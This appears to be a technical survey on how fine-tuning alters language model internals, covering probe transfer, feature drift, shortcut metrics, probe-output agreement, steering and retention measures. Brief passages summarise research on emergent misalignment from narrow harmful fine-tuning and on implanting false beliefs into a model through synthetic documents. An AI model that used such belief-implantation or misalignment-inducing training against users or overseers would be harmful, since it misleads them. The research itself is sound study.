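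Part of the explanation is that a moderate rotation weakens a probe only slightly. If the two classes form equal round clouds in activation space, the old probe keeps cos θ of the separation after a rotation by angle θ, or 87% for 30°. If a successor's own probe would reach an AUROC of 0.92, the old probe would then reach about 0.89. The probes on the distilled models did slightly better than this, keeping between 88% and 98% of the separation. Some of the rotation may have been in directions that the probes ignore, but the evidence for this comes from only four pairs of models.

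A split-half correction for noise changed the cosines by at most 0.03, so noise explains little of the rotation. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How" or was longer than the median. Under distillation, these directions rotated by amounts comparable to the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. A company that finds a 30° rotation in its complaint direction should therefore check whether irrelevant directions rotated as far.

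A probe that still works after the feature direction rotates may be detecting a cue. The base-model probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. At their default threshold, they also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so what transferred was partly sensitivity to alarming language.

### Stable directions and changed answers

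A model's output can also change greatly while a direction barely moves. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin, using 300 questions and answers for each. The models spoke in character in 98.4% of identity tests. They also fitted a probe that separates true from false statements to each fine-tuned model, including some that played fictional and contemporary characters. Across 30 characters, the cosine between the new probes and the original model's truth probe was about 0.97. For the Darwin model, the old and new probes' rankings of 14,400 statements had a correlation of 0.99.

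The value of 0.97 comes from layer 30. At layer 56, the average cosine for the historical figures was 0.82. The original probe fell to chance on statements in chat format between layers 24 and 30 and worked on them only in deeper layers. The 0.97 therefore describes plain statements at a layer where the probe could not read the same kind of statement in a conversation. It also has no noise ceiling, but the probes were trained on the same statements, which should keep the noise low.

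Other kinds of fine-tuning rotated the truth direction more. Open Character Training, a longer procedure that also trains the model on self-descriptions in character, lowered the average cosine at layer 56 to 0.40. Training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can cause harmful behaviour more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. This training lowered the average cosine to 0.58 in Llama 3.3 70B and to 0.35 in Qwen 2.5 14B.

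The old direction was still useful even at a cosine of 0.40. After character training, Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much more the truth score rose for falsehoods the character would have accepted than for those the character would have rejected. On a scale where the model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true one scores 1, the difference was 0.20 with a refitted probe and only 0.04 with the frozen one. It was 0.39 when they kept the frozen probe's direction but recalculated the scale for the trained model, so most of the frozen probe's apparent failure came from its calibration.

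### Features that stay while their activity changes

A model can also keep a feature but activate it on different texts. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Feature Drift* that this is a common effect of fine-tuning. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few directions (features) chosen from a large dictionary. They trained one at each of three depths in six base models, each with 65,536 features and 100 active at a time. They then applied the same dictionaries to the chat versions of those models.

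The base dictionaries still described the chat models' activations fairly well. They failed to reconstruct about 5 percentage points more of the variation when the texts changed from ordinary documents to conversations, and another 2 or 3 points more when the chat model replaced the base model. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9 points better.

This success could just mean that the two models' activations were similar. Galichin and colleagues therefore selected tokens for which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (13% to 17% of tokens). Even on these tokens, the dictionary's reconstruction error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the error from substituting the base model's activation. But the active features had changed. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features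 in each model, they shared about 18 to 67. Some turnover is expected because a tiny change in an activation can move a feature into or out of the top 100.

The researchers then studied refusals of harmful requests in Gemma 2 2B. They selected the 64 features that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, and did the same for the base model. Only five features appeared in both sets. Removing a direction built from the chat model's set reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's set reduced it to about 70%. This supports the idea that chat training put existing features to a new use, at least for refusal.

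In the complaint model, the complaint direction could stay fixed, with a cosine of 1 throughout, while its meaning changes. For example, thank-you notes that mention "refund" could start to score higher along it. To detect the change, the company can plot a frozen probe's average score separately for each of the four combinations of concept and cue.

### When the settled direction is the cue

The direction may also have mostly represented the cue from the start. Suppose the model represents complaints and the word "refund" along perpendicular directions, and the word shifts the activations five times as far as the concept does. Because the word occurs in 98% of complaints and 2% of other texts, the class-mean difference on target texts has a cosine of 0.98 with the direction for "refund", and it is perfectly stable if nothing changes between checkpoints.

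The company should therefore fit two directions on crossed texts, one for complaints and one for the presence of "refund". If the direction from the target texts is much closer to the "refund" direction than to the complaint direction, the target probe mainly detects the word. The company can also compare the two crossed directions to see whether the model represents the concept and the cue separately.

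Singh made this second comparison the basis of a measure called Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement (CDRE):

CDRE = |cos(w_c, w_s)|,

where w_c is the direction of a probe for the label and w_s that of a probe for the cue. Singh's hypothesis is that a cue does most harm when the two directions line up in the deeper layers. A cue that is easy to read but perpendicular to the label should do less damage.

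The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. At every tenth of the training run, Singh averaged the activations over each text's tokens and fitted both probes at every layer. Two tasks were to judge whether film reviews from SST-2 were positive or negative. In one, the cue was letter case, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, the cue was an opening label, "Speaker 1:" for positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" for negative ones. The third task used MNLI sentence pairs, and its cue was the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first.

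The capitalisation cue did the most harm. When 99% of the training texts followed it, Llama's accuracy on ordinary text fell to about chance, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Most of Llama's decline came between 95% and 99%. Its accuracy gap between texts with and without the cue was 14.4 points at 90%, 17.8 points at 95% and about 51 points at 99%. Throughout the 99% runs, CDRE in the deeper layers was between about 0.26 and 0.28 for Llama and between 0.31 and 0.34 for Gemma. For the speaker prefix, Singh reports final values of 0.007 and 0.009, although probes could detect the prefix almost perfectly.

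### Training against the alignment

Singh then added a penalty to the training loss to keep the two directions apart:

L = L_task + λ · L_CDRE, with λ = 0.1.

The penalty discourages the last layer's activations along the label direction from correlating with those along the cue direction. Training refits the two probes on a balanced pool of texts every 10 steps after step 50. Singh compared the penalty with Just Train Twice, which trains a model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them five times the weight in a second round. In all the runs below, 99% of training examples followed the cue, and accuracy was measured on test texts where the cue doesn't help.

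| Cue and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With CDRE penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals, Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker prefix, Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker prefix, Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap, Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap, Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

Singh concludes that the penalty helps when the directions are aligned and does little when they are already nearly perpendicular. Just Train Twice had few errors to upweight in the capitals task, because the first Llama model got only 7 of 10,000 training examples wrong. The penalty also lowered Llama's final CDRE for capitals from 0.28 to 0.07, but it was designed to reduce CDRE, so the accuracy figures are more important evidence.

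### How far to trust the CDRE results

All four reported accuracy gains are exactly 10.0 points, across two tasks and two models, and both speaker-prefix results fell by exactly 0.2 points. With 2,000 test examples, a 10-point gain has a standard error of at least about 0.7 points. Even if the true effect were identical in all four cases, the chance that independent results would agree to a tenth of a point is well below one in a thousand. Nothing in the method explains this agreement, so someone should repeat the experiment before relying on the penalty.

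The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether runs were repeated. The main text fixes the random seed at 42 throughout. An appendix says that its charts show further runs with three other seeds, but these curves are labelled "illustrative" in the charts, so it is unclear how much results vary between runs. Some other apparent inconsistencies are easier to explain. For example, Llama's accuracy with the capitals cue is 49.0% in one experiment and 69.6% in the other, but the latter used 10,000 training examples rather than 2,000, so it had about 100 examples without the cue rather than 20.

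A low CDRE also doesn't reliably go with a small gap. Llama had a 30-point gap with the speaker prefix and a 15-point gap with word overlap, but in the charts its CDRE was between roughly 0.09 and 0.15 for both cues. The final values reported for the prefix are near zero, and the difference may arise because the charts and the final values come from different layers or training set sizes. Even within the capitals task, the model with the higher CDRE had the smaller gap in both experiments.

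CDRE can miss a shortcut because the angle between two directions doesn't show which of them the output uses. Suppose the model represents complaints along direction u and "refund" along a perpendicular direction v, and its output depends on h · (u + v). CDRE is 0, but the word affects the answer as much as the concept does. To find out which directions the output uses, the company would have to change the activations and see what happens to the answers.

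The film-review probe set also contained only 100 texts, some of which Singh set aside for testing, while the activations have more than 1,000 dimensions. Singh gives no noise ceiling for the directions. The charts don't include the untuned models or runs without a cue, so they can't show how much of the alignment came from biased fine-tuning.

A correlation between the label and the cue in the probe texts could have raised CDRE by itself. If the label and cue lie along perpendicular directions of equal strength, each value is equally common, and their correlation is ρ, the cosine between their class-mean differences is

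2ρ / (1 + ρ²).

A correlation of only 0.1 gives a cosine of about 0.20. Correlations of that size often arise by chance when researchers choose 100 texts without balancing the combinations. Logistic regression can correct for part of the correlation, but usually not all of it when the activations are noisy.

Singh describes the probe set as balanced with a "50/50 shortcut mix", which leaves it unclear whether the label and cue were independent. If all four combinations were equally common, the correlation was zero. But the phrase could also mean that half the texts followed the training rule and half had no added formatting. Capitals would then appear in 25 of the 50 negative texts and none of the positive ones, a correlation of 0.58. If we again assume the two features are equally strong, the class-mean differences would have a cosine of about 0.87 even if the model kept them completely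 separate.

The same design could give a low CDRE for the speaker prefix. If the cue probe detected whether a text had any prefix, the correlation would be zero, because half the positive and half the negative texts would have one. If it detected which speaker was named, the correlation would be high. The contrast between capitals and prefixes may therefore come partly from the probe set. A company that uses CDRE can avoid this problem by fitting both probes on several hundred exactly crossed texts, and should compare the result with the untuned model and with probes for an irrelevant label.

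## Behavioural agreement: does the output follow what the probe reads?

Probe scores and feature directions describe the model's activations, but customers receive only its answers. The company can run each crossed text through the model once, record the probe's reading and the model's answer, and count how often they match. It should fit the probe on other crossed texts, because a probe fitted on target texts may detect only the word "refund".

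### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose the company gets these counts from 1,000 crossed texts at one checkpoint.

| | Model answers "complaint" | Model answers "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads "complaint" | 360 | 140 |
| Probe reads "other" | 140 | 360 |

The probe and the model agree on 720 texts, or 72%. Two coin tosses would agree about half the time, so the company should correct for chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, for which *Limits to classification performance by relating Kullback-Leibler divergence to Cohen's Kappa* (2024) gives the formula

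κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share that independent labelling would produce. The probe and the model each label half the texts "complaint", so p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and κ = 0.22 / 0.5 = 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its standard error here is about 0.03, and with only 100 texts it would be about 0.09.

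Kappa depends on how common each label is. Suppose the probe and the model each flag 5% of ordinary messages as complaints, but never the same ones. They still agree on 90% of messages. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is about −0.05. The balanced crossed set usually avoids such skewed label rates.

High agreement doesn't imply high accuracy. If the probe and the model both followed the word on every crossed text, kappa would be 1, but each would be right only half the time. But a difference in accuracy does limit agreement. A probe that is right on 90% of texts and a model that is right on 70% can agree on at most 80%.

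*Beyond accuracy* (2020) calculates kappa from whether each answer is right instead of from the labels themselves, and calls the result error consistency. With accuracies of 90% and 70%, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, so an observed agreement of 72% gives an error consistency of 0.18. The maximum possible agreement, 80%, would give only 0.41. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the measure is always 0 when exactly one of the two makes no mistakes, and undefined when neither makes any. The company should therefore report both accuracies next to either version of kappa.

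Behavioural agreement is different from how often the fine-tuned model's answers match the starting model's. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the answers about complaints. On unrelated inputs, the match rate measures retention.

### Four combinations of right and wrong

The next table divides the same 1,000 texts by whether the word "refund" points to the right label.

| | Word points to the right label | Word points to the wrong label |
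|---|---|---|
| Probe right, model right | 465 | 195 |
| Probe right, model wrong | 5 | 235 |
| Probe wrong, model right | 25 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 55 |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0 |

The overall kappa of 0.44 does not show the large difference between the columns. The model's answers match the presence of "refund" on 780 texts (kappa 0.56), so they follow the word more closely than they follow the probe.

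When the probe and the model's output are both correct, the model may be using what the probe reads. The 465 texts on the left are weak evidence of this, because the word alone would produce the same answers. The 195 on the right are better evidence.

When only the probe is correct, the concept is present in the activations but the answer doesn't reflect it. The 235 such texts on the right are the clearest sign of a shortcut in this example.

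When the probe and the model are both wrong on a text where the word "refund" misleads, both have given the label that the word suggests. These 55 texts still count as agreement. If the probe and the model both detected only "refund", all 500 texts on the right would fall into this row and kappa would be 1.

When the model is right and the probe is wrong, the probe may have missed information that the model uses. That information could be in another layer, at another token, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports possible cases from tests of six models on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a word's antonym. Nadaf took the average activation for prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average for prompts without them, and added the difference to the model's activations. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, this made the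 model answer correctly more than 10% of the time, although applying its output layer to activations from earlier layers rarely put the right answer among the top ten tokens.

A small nonlinear probe could read the answer in five of the ten cases. The other five are only suggestive, because Nadaf probed activations without the added vector. The vector may have started a computation in later layers, in which case the probed activations would not contain the answer.

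### When only the probe is right

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-way breakdown for a real model. The study asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each of 920 user requests needed outside information, needed calculation or other processing, and changed something, such as a booking. Linear probes got all three answers right on 94.0% of requests, and the model did on 68.0%. Only the probes were right on 29.6%, and only the model on 3.6%. The error consistency calculated from these figures is about 0.03, so whether the probes were right on a request was almost unrelated to whether the model was.

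The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the model got definitions and four examples. Most of the gap came from the question about outside information, and the model may have understood that category differently from the researchers. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes' joint accuracy fell to 60%, though the best text-only baseline reached only 39%. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the information the probes read when it chooses a tool.

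*Causal Tongue-Tie* summarises such results in one number:

Δ = probe accuracy − output accuracy.

This equals the share of texts on which only the probe is right minus the share on which only the output is right. In the complaint example, it is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. The paper calls an answer "encoded" only if two conditions hold. The same probe must give the opposite reading when the text is edited to make the opposite answer correct, and control probes, including one with a random direction, must stay at chance. The company could test the first condition by rewriting a complaint as a thank-you note that keeps the word "refund".

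A badly placed threshold in the model's answers can also produce a positive Δ, just as one can lower a frozen probe's accuracy. The company should therefore compare the probe's AUROC with that of the model's own probabilities.

Researchers should also compare the probe with simple classifiers on any text the model has written. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models write out their answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible answer predicts correctness at least as well as probes on the activations. Without this comparison, researchers may conclude that a model has hidden knowledge when the clues are in its answer.

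A probe can often identify the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model picked the wrong item from about 50 candidates, a final-layer probe still identified the right one 73.9% of the time. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested whether models can work out who performs the action in a sentence. On a 14-billion-parameter model, a trained probe scored 100%, while the model's answers and a readout through its own output layer both scored 79.2%. The paper concludes that the probe's capacity doesn't explain the gap. But the whole gap at this size is between the trained probe and the model's own readout, so the probe may still have found information the model cannot use.

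### Giving the information to the output layer

If a model's activations contain the concept but its answers don't depend on it, retraining only the last layer may be enough to correct the answers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on the Waterbirds photographs, in which the background is the shortcut. The test measured worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified worst.

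When every training photograph had the expected background, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, compared with 94.7% for a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The network could recognise the birds, but the background often overrode that information. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, using a small set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. The last layer is a linear classifier, so this is equivalent to fitting a probe on crossed data and using its output as the network's answer. On standard tests, the method matched or beat methods that need much more computation.

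The Waterbirds result has limits. In another experiment, each picture had an easy digit at the top and a harder image below, and the digit always gave the right label during training. The network scored 0% on its worst combination of digit and image. A new classifier could still read the harder image well from the activations in two versions of the task, but not in the version that used photographs of cars and trucks. The Waterbirds network had also learned from a large image collection before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning taught it to recognise birds.

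*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) later applied the method to medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to misleading cues.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, followed the gap between probe and output during training. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones, trained several kinds of image network, and compared the networks with probes at successive checkpoints. The networks' accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose at first, then fell as they memorised the wrong labels. The best probes' accuracy usually rose with the networks' but fell less afterwards. The researchers say the networks kept "latent generalization" that no longer showed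 in their answers.

One of their probes represents each class by a single vector, computed from the activations of the training images with that label. Putting these vectors in the last layer raised the network's test accuracy in most cases, without further training. ResNet-18, the most modern network they tested, was an exception. Its later layers held no more usable information than its answers showed, and at low levels of label noise the edit lowered its accuracy.

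Ordinary logistic-regression probes often did not show the effect, because their accuracy tended to fall with the network's. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that these probes fit the wrong labels too closely. Their best probes also scored well above chance on some untrained networks, so a comparison with checkpoint zero is still necessary.

### Wrappers

Fine-tuning may leave an existing ability in place and add only a small transformation that changes how the model uses it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues call this transformation a wrapper in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). In one experiment, they built a transformer that counts how often one symbol occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count another symbol. In the fine-tuning strings, the new symbol always occurred a fixed number of times more than the old one. The model could therefore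 get every training answer right by counting the old symbol and adding that number, but this rule fails on strings without the pattern.

Across the experiments, removing a few weights or neurons was often enough to bring back the old behaviour. A linear probe could still read the answers the original model would have given, and a short period of training on the old task quickly restored the ability. If the complaint model changes in this way, its probe scores on crossed texts could stay flat while its answers increasingly follow the word "refund".

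Most of the evidence comes from small artificial models, with some support from a model trained on simple stories, so it doesn't show how often large models acquire wrappers. More recent work is compatible with the idea. For example, Galichin and colleagues found that chat training repurposes existing features.

### Removing or adding a direction

Retraining the last layer shows that a model could use the information, but doesn't show whether it was using it before. To test that, the company can change the activations and measure what happens to the answers. It can remove a direction by giving every text the same value along it:

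h′ = h − ((h − μ) · ŵ) ŵ,

where ŵ is the feature direction scaled to length 1 and μ is the average activation. Or it can add the direction with strength λ: h′ = h + λŵ.

Removal is the basis of a method that Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). As *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) explains, the full test has four steps:

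1. Check that a probe can read the property.
2. Remove the property and see whether the model performs worse.
3. Remove the same number of random directions and see whether that does less damage.
4. Give the model the property's value again and see whether its performance recovers.

The original method removes one direction after another until a classifier can no longer detect the property, but this can also remove related properties. The later paper therefore recommends more precise methods, such as mean projection, which removes the difference between the class means.

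For the complaint model, the most useful texts are those where the word "refund" and the label disagree. On these texts, removing the complaint direction should lower accuracy if the answers depend on the concept, and removing the "refund" direction should raise it if they depend on the word. When the two directions overlap, removing one also removes part of the other, so the company should repeat the test with only the part of each direction that is perpendicular to the other.

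To judge the effect of adding a direction, the company can use a score from Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*:

z = (e − μ_random) / σ_random.

Here e is the average change in the output, and μ_random and σ_random are the mean and standard deviation of the changes from random directions of the same length. Suppose adding the complaint direction raises the log-odds of answering "complaint" by 0.9, and random directions raise them by 0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then z is 4. If adding the "refund" direction at the same length raises the log-odds by 2.5, its z is 12. Both directions affect the answer, but the "refund" cue has the stronger effect.

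Xun applied the test to six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, at eight checkpoints from pretraining. Probes could read the correct answer almost perfectly from step 1,000 at every size, but the largest model's own output reached an AUROC of 0.909 only at the last checkpoint. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction changed the output no more than adding random directions did. It made the answers significantly worse in four combinations and significantly better in one. With 48 tests at this threshold, about two significant results would occur by chance, so the single improvement is weak evidence.

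Nearly perfect probe scores at such an early stage could also mean that the wording of the prompts revealed the answers. The test also used the probe's direction at a single layer, which may be the wrong direction to add even if the model uses the concept.

### Why a good probe can be a poor lever

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested this last possibility. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. The study tried a range of directions on three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters:

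w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ,

where Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix, Δ is the class-mean difference, and λ here sets how much the direction corrects for noise. With a small λ the direction is close to the best probe, and with a very large λ it is the mean difference. A stronger push changes everything more, so the researchers compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

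The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, adding the best probe's direction changed the answers only 21% to 64% as much as adding the mean difference did. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The earlier two-number example shows why. Its best probe subtracts the second number to cancel noise, so adding the probe's direction to the activations also changes that number, which has nothing to do with complaints.

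Sentiment was a partial exception. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and some directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) also found that probes include directions with little effect on the output. Restricting probes to the directions with the largest effect made them much better for steering and hardly worse for detection. So if adding the probe's direction has no effect, the company should try the class-mean difference from crossed texts before concluding that the model does not use the concept.

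*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successfully steering a model along a direction gives researchers a means of control but doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. The direction may mix several concepts or act through a shortcut, and other directions may work equally well. Evidence from both adding and removing the direction is stronger, especially if the effects hold for different wordings.

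### Testing whether agreement survives pressure

A probe and an output can agree in one setting and disagree in another. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found this in *Believe It or Not*, which tested how deeply a model adopts false facts, such as cakes baking at 450°F instead of 350°F. They implanted 24 statements in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by persuasive prompting, direct edits to the weights, or fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with ordinary web pages.

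They tested generality with tasks in which the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. They tested robustness by telling the model to question what it had learned, or by having another model argue against it. They also read the model's internal activations with probes trained to separate true from false statements about other subjects.

Prompting did well on both the generality tests and the probe test, where the probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. But the prompted model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Direct edits performed poorly overall. The fine-tuned models kept most claims under pressure, except some of the most implausible. One fine-tuned model, trained to accept a false law of gravity, used it in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

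A stricter probe also gave different results. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to detect falsehoods, testing each on a topic left out of its training. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Detecting an implanted falsehood doesn't prove that the model treats it as false, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise and the probe may have detected that style instead.

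The company can adapt these tests by measuring agreement again after rephrasing the task, or after telling the model that mentioning a refund doesn't by itself make a message a complaint. If that instruction corrects many answers while the probe's readings stay the same, the model was already able to tell complaints from other messages but was relying on the word "refund" to answer.

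## Retention: how much of the starting model is left intact

To check whether fine-tuning has damaged the model's arithmetic or its knowledge of geography, the company runs its retention set of unrelated inputs through every checkpoint and compares the activations, next-word probabilities or answers with the starting model's. The earlier measurements use customer messages, so they can't be used to detect this damage.

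### CKA, KL divergence and task accuracy

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations. The company records the activation at one layer for each of n texts, which gives a matrix X for the starting model and a matrix Y for the fine-tuned one. Each row is a text and each column is one of the numbers in the activation. After subtracting every column's average, the company can use the formula for linear CKA given in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026):

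CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes from listing the dot products between all pairs of texts in each model and taking the cosine between the two lists. CKA is therefore 1 when the texts keep the same arrangement relative to one another. Unlike the cosine between feature directions, it doesn't change when the whole activation space rotates.

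CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and fine-tuning replaces the second with unrelated values of the same spread. CKA between the original and fine-tuned activations is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, although everything the second number represented is gone.

CKA is also too high when measured on few texts. If two models' activations are random and unrelated, with d dimensions of equal variance, their CKA on n texts averages roughly d/(n + d). For d = 2,000, that is 0.91 with 200 texts and 0.09 with 20,000. Real activations vary mainly in far fewer directions, so the bias is smaller, but the company should still use thousands of texts or a version of CKA that corrects for this bias.

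Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' predictions of the next token:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σᵥ p₀(v) ln(p₀(v) / p(v)),

where p₀(v) and p(v) are the probabilities that the starting and fine-tuned models give to token v. The company averages this over all positions in the same fixed texts. Suppose the starting model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and the fine-tuned model gives it 60%, with the other tokens sharing the rest in unchanged proportions. The divergence is 0.9 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.23. Both models still answer "Paris", so accuracy is the same.

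KL divergence doesn't measure changes inside the model that don't affect its output. It also can't distinguish lost knowledge from a new habit, such as starting every answer with "Certainly".

Accuracy on unrelated tasks is the most direct measure of what users would notice. Retention can be calculated as the new accuracy as a percentage of the old, or as the share of originally correct answers that are still correct. If the model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right both before and after fine-tuning, but loses 100 right answers and gains 100 others, the first figure is 100% and the second is 87.5%.

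Accuracy covers only the tasks in the test. In one experiment in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, a method used a few old commonsense questions to protect the model's earlier abilities, but the model still lost accuracy on four of five other benchmarks. Accuracy can also fall for superficial reasons. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out that a mismatch in format between tasks can look like a loss of capability. A model fine-tuned to label complaints might answer a geography question with "other" because it was trained to give that label.

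### Measuring every layer at every checkpoint

The company compares every checkpoint with the starting model on a fixed set of inputs and plots a separate curve for each layer and input type.

Averaging over layers can hide the differences that matter. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examined methods for making an image classifier forget part of its training data, and compared the resulting models with one retrained without that data. CKA scores barely differed between methods in the first three of the network's four layers, where even the original classifier, before any forgetting, scored about 0.9. The study therefore makes its main comparisons near the output.

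Outputs and activations can also change at different speeds. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied transformers that had learned an artificial grammar and were then trained on text without some of its rules. The models quickly suppressed the missing rules in their outputs, but their internal representations of those rules drifted slowly. An early checkpoint could therefore have a large KL divergence and a CKA close to 1.

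No particular value of CKA or KL divergence marks the start of serious forgetting. For comparison, the company can train a second copy of the model on ordinary text for the same number of steps and measure how much its scores change.

### An early warning in image-text models

*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Ruize Xia) provides the clearest evidence that similarity can predict forgetting. CLIP matches images with text, so it can classify images with no further training (zero-shot) by choosing among captions such as "a photo of a dog". Fine-tuning it on one kind of image usually lowers its zero-shot accuracy on others. Xia wanted to predict this loss without a labelled test set for the other tasks.

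Xia fine-tuned CLIP on about 1,500 satellite images of land use or a similar number of pet photographs. Half the runs changed all the weights of the image encoder, and the rest used LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small additions to them. Xia ran each combination of dataset and method with four learning rates and three random seeds, making 48 runs of six epochs each. Xia defined retention as the percentage of the original zero-shot accuracy that a model kept on CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday images in 100 classes.

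CKA measured how similar each fine-tuned model's representations were to the original model's, using 200 or 222 unlabelled images from the new task and averaging over 12 layers. Its rank correlation with final retention was 0.959 after the first of six epochs and 0.960 at the end of training, so the score after one epoch was about as useful as the final score for predicting which runs would forget the most.

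It could do so because the order of the runs hardly changed after the first epoch. The learning rate was near its peak during that epoch, when the median run made 40% of its total weight change. Xia warns that early CKA may be less informative if the learning rate rises more slowly.

Xia settled the analysis before repeating the experiment on textures and traffic signs. The correlation was 0.938 after the first epoch and 0.952 at the end of training.

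These correlations are partly due to large differences between datasets and training methods. Within a single dataset and method, the average correlation was 0.79. The study also had too few configurations to show that CKA was better than two simpler signals, the change in CLIP's final output vectors (−0.92) and the relative change in its weights (−0.84).

CKA worked less well for choosing a model. Among the satellite runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, choosing by CKA gave a model with 50.1% retention, while a random choice would have averaged 41.2%.

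The change in how widely the model spread its attention over an image had a correlation of only 0.36 with retention, although Xia had expected attention patterns to reveal forgetting. Greater forgetting went with wider attention in some settings and narrower attention in others.

The next table gives the average results for the learning rates that did best on validation data.

| New task | Method | Accuracy on new task | CKA | Retention on CIFAR-100 | Retention on food photographs |
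|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | All weights | 97.2% | 0.802 | 41.2% | 83.6% |
| Satellite images | LoRA | 95.2% | 0.900 | 86.4% | 99.0% |
| Pets | All weights | 88.3% | 0.676 | 21.8% | 39.7% |
| Pets | LoRA | 89.9% | 0.935 | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Textures | All weights | 71.8% | 0.743 | 21.4% | 33.8% |
| Textures | LoRA | 71.2% | 0.945 | 85.0% | 87.4% |
| Traffic signs | All weights | 94.6% | 0.711 | 7.0% | 8.8% |
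| Traffic signs | LoRA | 80.8% | 0.876 | 67.2% | 97.6% |

A model can do very well on its new task but lose most of its other abilities. The fully fine-tuned traffic-sign models classified 94.6% of signs correctly, but their accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 61.3% to about 4%, where guessing would score 1%. On the pets task, LoRA was slightly more accurate and lost almost no accuracy elsewhere.

CKA alone doesn't determine retention. After full fine-tuning, the pet models had a lower CKA than the traffic-sign models but kept about three times as much of their CIFAR-100 accuracy. Retention also depends on which unrelated task is used to measure it. The fully fine-tuned satellite models kept 41.2% of their accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 83.6% on food.

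Xia could recover much of the lost accuracy by interpolating between the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

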